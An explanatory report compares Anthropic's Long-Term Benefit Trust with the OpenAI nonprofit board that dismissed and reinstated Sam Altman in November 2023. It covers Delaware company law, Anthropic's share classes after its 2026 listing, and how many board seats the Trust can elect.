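# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust compared with the OpenAI board that failed in 2023

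## The two companies and the legal forms they use

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a body of up to five trustees who own no stake in Anthropic and elect most of its directors. Anthropic, which builds the Claude AI models, and its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both began with the worry that investors alone should not steer such a powerful technology. OpenAI's solution was a charity whose board controlled the business. In November 2023 that board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within five days. Since then, the obvious question about the Trust has been whether it would fare any better.

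Answering it takes some fairly dry company law, most of it from Delaware, the state where Anthropic and most other large American companies incorporate.

### What a board does and who chooses it

A board of directors is a small group responsible for a company as a whole, but it mostly does not run the company day to day. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its company law, lists overseeing long-term strategy and hiring and firing executive officers among the board's jobs. The chief executive and other top managers then hire everybody else.

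Shareholders normally elect the board every year, unless the company has staggered its directors' terms, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Roven v. Cotter*. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director, with or without a reason.

What shareholders cannot do is skip the board. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015), a note on a Delaware ruling, concerns a majority shareholder who tried exactly that. The court struck the appointments down, since managing the business is the directors' job. So an owner with 90% of the votes who wants a new chief executive has to go the long way round: replace enough directors, then have the new board vote. That owner still has the last word, because directors who refuse can lose their seats. The chief executive, meanwhile,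 may have the backing of every employee and customer and still lose the job to a majority of directors at a single meeting. A company's charter or bylaws can demand a larger majority, and a charter can give some directors extra votes, but otherwise three votes on a board of five are enough. (On paper, anyway. OpenAI's directors had the votes.)

### The legal forms

A share class is a set of shares with identical rights. The company sets those rights in its charter, or certificate of incorporation, which also states the company's purpose. The charter can give voting rights to one class and the claim on profits to another. In Delaware, it can also let one class alone elect particular directors, in which case only that class can remove those directors without cause.

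The Trust's power rests on that reservation. It holds Class T stock, and through it elects and removes most of Anthropic's board (the Trust-elected directors, whom the company's filings call "Class T directors"). Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026 under a new charter, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for investors, describes the five classes of stock that now exist:

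| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes most directors; no general vote | No |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders (the Founder LLC) | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, including the election of the remaining directors | No |
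| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic introduced Class E and the single Class F share, the founders' share, when it listed. Class T is older, and Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who had helped design the arrangement, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in October 2023. Class T shares then carried a very small financial claim, but they now carry none.

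A supermajority is a voting threshold well above half, such as two-thirds or three-quarters. Companies require one for decisions they don't want made easily. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can override the trustees by voting to change or end the Trust without their consent.

A charity has no owners to elect its directors, so the directors often choose their own successors, as the board of a nonprofit hospital does. They must serve the charity's stated purpose, and a state's attorney general can go to court if they stray from it. A charity can also control an ordinary business, in which case the charity's directors decide who runs the business.

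Under Delaware Code's *§ 362. Public benefit corporation defined* (2021), a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic states in its prospectus that its public benefit is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Ordinary company law applies to public benefit corporations except where Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* adds to it or departs from it, so shareholders elect the board, as in other companies, unless the charter provides otherwise.

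In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it to benefit others, typically named people such as the donor's grandchildren. A purpose trust serves an aim instead. Anthropic's Trust holds Class T stock as its property, and its aim mirrors the company's stated purpose. The trust agreement is a contract that sets the rules, including those for amending or ending the arrangement.

### Why the founders did not want ordinary shareholder control

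*Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, collects statements by OpenAI's founders about their motives. In 2015 Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman feared that Google, which had bought the leading AI laboratory, DeepMind, would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The founders did not want a company that answers to shareholders, as Google does, to build it first. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". By 2020 he was also saying that AGI might capture so much of all future wealth that no one group of investors should have it.

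The letter's signatories opposed a plan to restructure OpenAI and chose quotations that helped their case. But the quotations fit what OpenAI published at the time, so there is little reason to doubt that the founders meant them.

Anthropic justified the Trust on economic grounds. Its announcement began with the powers that shareholders hold in a normal company. They elect and remove directors, and only they can sue them. Directors also often receive part of their pay in shares. All of this pushes a board towards the shareholders' financial interests. For most businesses that is tolerable, because customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that protect them. The general public cannot bargain over costs that fall on people outside a deal, such as smoke from a factory, which economists call externalities. Anthropic argued that the bigger a company's externalities, the worse ordinary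 shareholder control will serve the public, and that AI's externalities could be bigger than any before, at a time when the law has not caught up.

Becoming a public benefit corporation was not enough, because that form permits directors to weigh the public interest but gives nobody except shareholders any means of holding them to it. A director who took the mission seriously would still depend on shareholders for their seat. The Trust is meant to fill that gap by changing who elects directors.

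I find no hole in the argument that shareholders make a poor sole electorate for a company like this.

A handful of trustees with no financial stake will not necessarily do better. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it was not ready to hold it out as an example. It also expected conflicts between mission and profit to be rare, and wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events, such as a choice between checking a new model for catastrophic risks and getting it to market first. Years without such a conflict would therefore be weak evidence that the Trust works.

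### OpenAI: a charity, then a charity with a business

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Musk were co-chairs. The backers had pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI raised only $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, according to *Not for Private Gain*.

The most impressive AI systems were proving to be those that used the most computing power. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars, and that no legal structure that it knew of would let it raise the money and keep its mission. It therefore created a new company, OpenAI LP, with a "capped profit". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling, and everything above that went to the charity. For the first round of investors the ceiling was 100 times their investment, so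 someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion.

The cap dealt with Altman's worry about who would get the money, but OpenAI conceded no control to its investors. Its nonprofit board controlled the new company through a management company that the nonprofit owned outright, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the mission came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In March 2019, three of the board's eight members worked for the company, including Altman, the chief executive, whom the board had the power to dismiss.

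That was, in outline, the structure in November 2023. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business has since become a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in a reorganisation announced on 28 October 2025. Its investors now hold conventional shares, which rise in value with the company. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

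On paper, the two companies are now more alike than they were in 2023. Each is a public benefit corporation, and in each a body with a mission elects most or all of the board. But the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the business after the reorganisation, so it gains when the share price rises, while the Trust has no claim on Anthropic's profits. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, whereas Anthropic's trustees choose directors but do not sit on the board.

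### Anthropic: a committee, then a trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021, after disagreements with OpenAI over AI safety and the company's direction. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, became chief executive. His sister Daniela Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, became president.

Anthropic's founders organised the company as a public benefit corporation and planned a further safeguard almost at once. The documents for its first main funding round, the Series A of 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect directors. This was almost two years before Claude's release, and the committee was not due to choose its first director until 2023. In the interval, Anthropic looked for weak points in the design, improved the legal structure and searched for suitable people. The committee never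 took up its role in that form, but because of the plan, Anthropic's early investors knew when they invested that a body other than themselves would one day elect part of the board.

The Trust replaced the committee in 2023. When its Series C funding round closed that year, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock, which let the trustees elect a growing number of directors and, in time, a majority. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Later trustees would be elected by the existing ones, much as a charity's directors are. Anthropic announced the arrangement in September, and Morley and colleagues published their legal account of it on 28 October.

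OpenAI's board dismissed Altman about three weeks later. The Trust therefore cannot have been a response to the crisis, although most people heard of it only after OpenAI's troubles had made such arrangements interesting. Its founders may well have had OpenAI's structure in mind, having worked under it, though neither the announcement nor the lawyers' account mentions OpenAI. Anthropic drew up the new charter knowing what had happened in November 2023, so its drafters had the chance to fix any weakness it shares with OpenAI's old board.

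Anthropic adopted that charter when it sold shares to the public. It set the price at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, and trading on Nasdaq began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the sum raised at $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering.

### Dates

- **11 December 2015:** OpenAI announces its founding as a charity.
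- **11 March 2019:** OpenAI announces its capped-profit company, under the control of the charity's board.
- **January 2021:** Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- **2021:** Anthropic's Series A documents provide for a Long-Term Benefit Committee.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic announces the Trust, which has replaced the committee.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's nonprofit board dismisses Sam Altman and takes him back within five days.
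- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI announces that its business is now a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation.
- **1 June 2026:** Anthropic submits a confidential draft of its listing documents to the US securities regulator.
- **26 October 2026:** The company makes its plans public in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic's shares begin trading on Nasdaq.
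- **20 November 2026:** Anthropic (2026) announces that the offering has closed.

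## How OpenAI's board lost control in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and it did so on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night, it had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted him out gave up their seats as part of the deal.

### The directors and their doubts

The board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors, who neither worked for OpenAI nor held shares in it. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

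OpenAI's board had nine members at the end of 2022, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), which reconstructs the board's history from tax filings and press reports. The investor Reid Hoffman left in March 2023 because his investments might conflict with the role. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Elon Musk, left later that month, and the former congressman Will Hurd left in July because of his presidential campaign. None of the three was replaced, which left six directors.

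The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his sworn testimony in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He confided his concerns to Toner, and the independent directors asked him for supporting evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of lying consistently, undermining his executives and setting them against one another.

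He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions go away.

Toner gave similar reasons. She told the court in 2026 that there was no single cause, only a pattern of behavior related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

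### The five days

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board at a meeting Brockman did not attend. In the statement OpenAI (2023) published that day, the directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no example. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said a search for a permanent one had begun.

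The board also announced that Brockman would stay on as president, but he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied much of its computing power, yet it heard the news only a minute before the public did. It responded calmly at first, and O'Brien (2023) quoted a Microsoft statement that the company remained committed to Murati and her team.

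By Saturday, according to press reports that Fan and Nguyen cite, the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because investors and employees were pressing for it. The directors were also considering a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever remembered a call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He said he was very unhappy about the merger idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Toner testified that making Dario Amodei OpenAI's chief executive had seemed worth considering among a set of difficult options (Lopatto, 2026). Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

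On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had spent her two days as interim chief executive trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear soon threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a short account of the leadership changes.

The board lost control on Monday. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for them all. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and asked for two new independent directors, suggesting Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter.

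Nearly 670 of 700 employees signed that day, according to Fan and Nguyen. Later counts are higher. *Musk and Altman trade new blows*, from the news aggregator Particle News, reports that about 738 threatened to quit, and Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, gives a total staff of 770. Both pairs of figures come to about 96%. Sutskever also signed, and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He later testified that he had signed to try to save the company from destruction.

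Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman as president, both without board seats. The new board consisted of Taylor as chair, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only member kept from the old board. In a post on 29 November, covered by Fortune (2023), Altman confirmed that Sutskever would not be a director. Microsoft later gained a non-voting observer on the board.

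Sutskever left the company in 2024 and founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. Murati announced her own departure that September.

### The review and the trial

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their report, but it never published the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) pointed out.

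According to that summary, which OpenAI released in March 2024, the board removed Altman because he and the directors had lost trust in each other, and its public statement had described its reasons accurately. The directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal was within the board's "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

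The summary deserves some caution. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, as OpenAI (2023) announced at the time, and Taylor was one of the two people whom the employees had proposed in their letter demanding Altman's return. But nothing obliged Taylor and Summers to publish the finding that the old board had described its reasons accurately, which does Altman no favours. (Sutskever, for his part, said he had no reason to doubt their independence.)

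Much more came out in sworn testimony in spring 2026, when Musk's suit went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity's mission. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Nobody asked the jury to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, so the verdict does not settle that question.

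Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman was at times deceptive and would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Altman rejected these accusations and called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Taylor and Summers had defended him in 2024, writing that they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

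Sutskever is probably the most useful witness. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion and believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He had financial reasons to go easy on Altman, but he confirmed what he had written in the memo. He was just as frank about his own side's failings.

The WilmerHale summary appears to rule out safety as a reason for Altman's firing, while Toner has said that he gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. The directors acted because they had stopped believing Altman, not to stop a dangerous product, and they had to rely on his word about safety, among other subjects.

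### Six weaknesses

The board was small, it had empty seats, and half of its members were executives of the company it supervised. Dismissing Altman would have taken five votes on the nine-member board of 2022. With six members it took four, and exactly four directors supported it. Had Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd stayed and backed Altman, he would have survived by five votes to four. The three independent directors also needed the vote of Sutskever, an employee, who changed sides within three days. They kept their majority after his reversal, but they were left defending, as outsiders, a decision that its main instigator had disowned.

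Critics also questioned how independent those outsiders were. Fan and Nguyen point out that D'Angelo was developing Poe, an AI chat platform that they regard as a competitor to OpenAI, though D'Angelo does not. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI.

The directors also answered to nobody who could settle a dispute. Unlike ordinary shareholders, OpenAI's investors could not vote the board out, and they had agreed in writing that the mission came first. The arrangement was designed this way, but Microsoft and the employees still had plenty of power, and with no procedure for using it, they made threats. The two sides ended up bargaining over who would sit on the board of a charity. A rule for such disputes might have favoured the investors, but with one, everyone would at least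 have known on Friday how much opposition it took to overturn the decision.

The directors also had a duty to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it is hard to think of a decision that this duty rules out. According to Sutskever, OpenAI's executives told the board at a meeting after Altman's dismissal that the company would be destroyed without him, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He said Toner replied, in substance, that the company's destruction would be consistent with it. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong at that moment.

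Neither position is absurd. If an AI company has become dangerous, a charity that exists to protect humanity might reasonably let it collapse. But employees who had spent years building OpenAI were not going to accept that from directors who had not yet given them an example of what Altman had done. Under WilmerHale's conclusion, the board's duty allowed it to either dismiss Altman or keep him, so an outsider who thought the directors had chosen wrongly would have had very little to enforce.

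The board relied on Altman, the man it was supposed to oversee, for information. McCauley testified that she had liked the nonprofit structure when she joined in 2018, but that it worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter. Toner wasn't surprised, Lopatto reported, because she was used to "the board not being very informed about things". Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* described this as one example of a broader pattern in her testimony.

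The example is weaker than it sounds. Taylor and Summers replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Few people inside the company expected it to become a sensation. Toner's complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies, seems more serious. She said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while he presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. According to a press report that Fan and Nguyen quote, his control of the fund was temporary and he had no financial interest in it. Even so, a charity's board ought to know that its chief executive legally owns a fund that bears the charity's name.

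When the directors finally looked for other sources, they found mainly Murati, who supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever repeated her account of why Altman had left Y Combinator, a startup investor that Altman had run, without checking it with the colleague who had told her. He wrote that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review, but later admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through one. He named several people the board might want to interview, but never discussed with the other directors whether to interview them. When asked why he hadn't spoken to these people himself, he said that it had not occurred to him. These gaps don't show that the accusations were false, and nothing Sutskever learned afterwards changed his mind about them. But the board had so little access to OpenAI's staff that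 one unhappy executive could supply most of its case against Altman.

The directors had also not prepared a successor or a public explanation. Counting Altman, OpenAI had three chief executives between Friday, when the board dismissed him, and Tuesday. Murati, whom the board chose to replace him, wanted him back. The directors had 52 pages of reasons for the dismissal but published only one sentence of explanation. Even Shear, whom they had hired, couldn't get an explanation that satisfied him. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

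One defence of the secrecy is that the directors could hardly warn Microsoft or interview many of Altman's managers before the vote if they believed he would talk his way out of an inquiry. But that doesn't explain why they had so little to say afterwards.

Finally, OpenAI's value lay in its staff and in Microsoft's money and computers. The charity's board controlled the company, but it could not stop the staff from leaving or Microsoft from withdrawing its support. Nadella could therefore defeat the board without a vote by offering jobs to enough of OpenAI's staff.

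Not everyone who signed the letter did so out of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the court that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, SarkariForms reported. According to Quartz, Toner has said that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate. But the threat to leave put the same pressure on the board whether employees signed out of fear or loyalty.

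### Too weak, too free or badly led

People who have studied these events draw opposite lessons from them.

Toner and McCauley think that the board was too weak, and that any board like it would be. They had joined in the hope that OpenAI's self-governance could serve as a model. They concluded from experience that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and called for regulation instead (Toner and McCauley, 2024, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*). Business Insider reported that they still stood by the dismissal. Lawfare also concluded that a body able to overrule the chief executive may not be enough.

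Fan and Nguyen also find that the board had no strong way to check a dominant chief executive. They want the law to require AI startups to have a board committee of three independent safety experts. Such a committee might give directors better information, but it would not have saved OpenAI's board, which lost control even after voting to remove its chief executive.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue the opposite, that OpenAI's "mission guardians" had too few constraints. They use the term for people with the power to put a company's mission above its investors' wishes. In their view, these guardians harmed the investors and left OpenAI less committed to safety than before.

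Others think the structure was mostly sound and blame the people. Sutskever said that the board rushed because it was inexperienced "in board matters", and WilmerHale's list of omissions fits that view. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit's board should dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. On this view, the OpenAI directors were doing their job but did it badly. They could have put the accusations to Altman, checked them with the people Sutskever had named, found a successor who wanted the job and prepared a detailed statement for Friday.

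A better process would probably have changed a good deal at the start. Campbell's evidence suggests that some employees were open to persuasion, and a third of the staff walking out is a much smaller problem than 96%. It's less clear that the board would have won, because Microsoft could still have made its offer, and most employees would still have had to choose between a popular chief executive with a job for them and a board made up mostly of outsiders. The directors' freedom from outside control let them act carelessly on Friday, as Fried and Reiter's argument would predict, but they had lost that freedom by Monday. The bad process seems to have made the revolt nearly unanimous, and the revolt seems to have succeeded because the board had no control over the people and computers it was meant to govern.

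### OpenAI's board since then

The new board soon fixed some of this. In March 2024 it gave Altman his seat back and added three outsiders: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the delivery company Instacart. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees, which gives directors a source of information other than the chief executive. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer. That made nine directors, and Altman was the only one who worked for OpenAI.

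Since the reorganisation of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed every director of OpenAI Group, the company that now runs the business. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto safety-related decisions, under conditions set by state attorneys general.

OpenAI now has two boards, the Foundation's and the company's, where one used to do both jobs. In principle this is an improvement, because the Foundation's directors could replace the company's directors if the latter grew too close to the chief executive. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Taylor chairs both. A director who has just voted to keep Altman at a meeting of OpenAI Group is unlikely to overrule that vote at a meeting of the Foundation, even though the company's directors must balance profit against other interests and the Foundation's must serve its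 mission.

One clear advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors have the same information as the company's directors. In 2023, the directors who could dismiss Altman complained that they knew too little to use that power well.

Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board himself. Fried thinks its members are unlikely to do anything drastic soon but are no more constrained than the 2023 directors were, and he worries about their successors. Those successors would also have more to lose. Employees can still leave and OpenAI can still lose its computing power, and at the trial OpenAI's lawyer valued the Foundation's stake in the business at about $200 billion. Another walkout would cost the Foundation a large part of that.

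## How the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board

OpenAI's nonprofit board could vote to dismiss Sam Altman, but Anthropic's trustees can't dismiss anyone who works for the company. They elect directors, who decide who runs Anthropic, so the Trust's power over the company depends on how much of the board it has chosen. The Trust dates from 2023, but the directors it had chosen did not become a majority until April 2026. They lost that majority about five weeks later, when one of them resigned.

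### The special share

Only the Trust may hold Class T stock. It held 1,000 shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the charter as it stood shortly before the listing. The merger did not change how many directors the Trust can elect, because the charter gives the seats to the class as a whole.

The right to remove directors matters as much as the right to elect them, because directors can change their minds in office or gradually adopt the chief executive's views. If the trustees could only elect directors, they would have to wait for the next election to replace them. Other shareholders can't remove the directors the Trust elects without cause, unless they override the Trust itself.

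The pre-listing charter mentioned an unpublished "Voting Agreement" to which the Trust seemed to be a party, and loops pointed out that it might require the trustees to choose directors in particular ways. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because shareholders in private companies often use such agreements to agree on who gets which board seat.

### One seat of five, then two, then three

Anthropic's board had five seats in 2023. Morley and colleagues wrote that the Trust would elect one director at first, then two and eventually three. Each step would come once enough time had passed or Anthropic had raised enough money. Neither they nor Anthropic gave the dates or the sums, but Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay from 2024, took this to mean by 2027.

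| Stage | Seats on the board | Seats the Trust may fill | Other seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, from 2023 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Second stage | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Third stage | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| From February 2026 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Since the listing in November 2026 | 7 | 4, one of them with an extra approval rule | 3 |

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, dates the start of the second and third stages to July and November 2024, but its own fact-check marks both dates as unverifiable. If they are correct, the Trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board for well over a year before its appointees made up a majority.

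Tying the seats to fundraising made some sense because every large investment makes a company more powerful and adds to the number of people who want a return from it. The Trust's influence would therefore grow with the pressure it was meant to resist. In exchange, the same charter amendment gave investors in the Series C and later rounds a new board seat to fill.

Anthropic gave two reasons for not letting the Trust elect a majority of the board at once. The Trust was an experiment, and a gradual start would leave time to correct mistakes. The company also suspected that young businesses work best with simple governance and few people to consult, and that checks and balances matter more as a company matures and has more effect on society.

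Both reasons have some merit, but each has a weakness. A trial with one of five seats shows whether the trustees can pick a sensible director and get along with the company, but very little about what they would do with a majority, which was the part of the experiment that might make people nervous. The second reason assumes that a company grows slowly enough for its governance to keep up. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Nearly all of that growth happened during the period when the company was supposed to be small enough for simple governance.

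The delay left the Trust's directors in the minority. With one of five seats, the Trust's director could be outvoted four to one, and with two, its directors still needed the vote of a director chosen by the founders or investors to win. Even a lone director is useful, because they hear what the rest of the board hears and can press objections. But if the trustees and the company had disagreed in 2024 about whether a model was safe to release, the trustees could have complained or resigned, and the company would still have done what it wanted.

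Even with three seats, the Trust's directors might not have been able to decide everything. Under earlier versions of the charter, loops notes, certain matters listed in a separate, secret agreement needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director whom the investors elected. Three directors out of five make 60%, and four out of seven make 57%, so a united group of Trust-elected directors would have fallen just short on these matters and needed the support of another colleague or the investors' director. The 61% figure seems chosen to make sure that three votes of five were not enough, though there may be an innocent explanation. The rule was no longer in the charter by October 2026, but loops thought that the investors' director probably kept some powers under another private contract.

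### Four seats of seven

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the Trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. Anthropic therefore kept its promise more than a year early. Four of seven is a slightly smaller share than three of five would have been. This makes no difference to an ordinary vote, but the trustees now have to find four suitable people instead of three.

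The listing left the Trust's four seats in place but changed who elects the other three directors. Previously, holders of common stock elected two (Dario and Daniela Amodei), and investors with voting preferred shares elected one (Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital). Now shareholders elect all three in a single general vote, and the founders' share carries a majority of that vote on its own. Anthropic had said in 2023 that the investors' seat would ensure that their perspectives were directly represented "on the board into the future", but the listing ended that arrangement about three years later.

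*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust and the founders' company can elect every director between them. Public investors who bought shares in November cannot elect any directors unless the founders disagree among themselves.

### The extra approval rule

Zinner mentions that one of the Trust's four seats has an "additional approval requirement". According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays TechCrunch, this requirement applies when the trustees choose the "designated" director for that seat or remove them without alleging misconduct. The board's nominating committee can then refuse to approve the decision and pass it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

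This matters because the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats freely. It needs a fourth for a majority, but it can face a vote over that seat and might lose.

The rule is even more awkward because the Trust's power over the board legally allows a senior executive to sit on the committee that can object to the Trust's choice. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors on its nominating committee, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

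The rule has some merit. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees had no formal say in who sat on the board, and they got their way by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would have a vote on a defined question, and trustees could find out how strongly they objected without waiting for them to resign. The employees might also take the Trust's side. But about 96% of OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive, and if the Trust wanted a new designated director during a similar dispute, it would be asking a similar group of employees to approve the choice.

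The rule constrains the trustees most when they want to replace a director. Once a designated director is in office, neither the committee nor the employees have any special power over how that director votes. A trustee's safest course is to seat someone independent-minded during a quiet year.

### What else the trustees can do

Anthropic must notify the trustees before taking certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Under the pre-listing charter, loops reports, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees can't vote down a transfer, but they can ask their directors to oppose it and replace directors who won't. How useful this is depends on how much notice they get, since a few days would leave time for little more than a phone call to each director.

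Whether the Trust can veto anything outright is less clear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. It appeared on 22 October, four days before Anthropic published its listing documents, and complains that the Trust's terms were undisclosed. The only veto that loops identifies in the pre-listing charter is a defensive one, which prevented anyone from converting Class T into ordinary shares without the Trust's consent. The article may be referring only to the Trust's power to elect a board majority, which could block a great deal.

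The trustees have stronger rights to information than to veto decisions. Morley and colleagues describe a contract under which they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may withhold some things, such as confidential customer information, or refuse a request whose cost would clearly outweigh its benefit. OpenAI's directors complained that they learned too little and too late, so a written right to ask is an improvement. It doesn't help with things the trustees don't know to ask about, such as the product launch that nobody had mentioned to OpenAI director Helen Toner.

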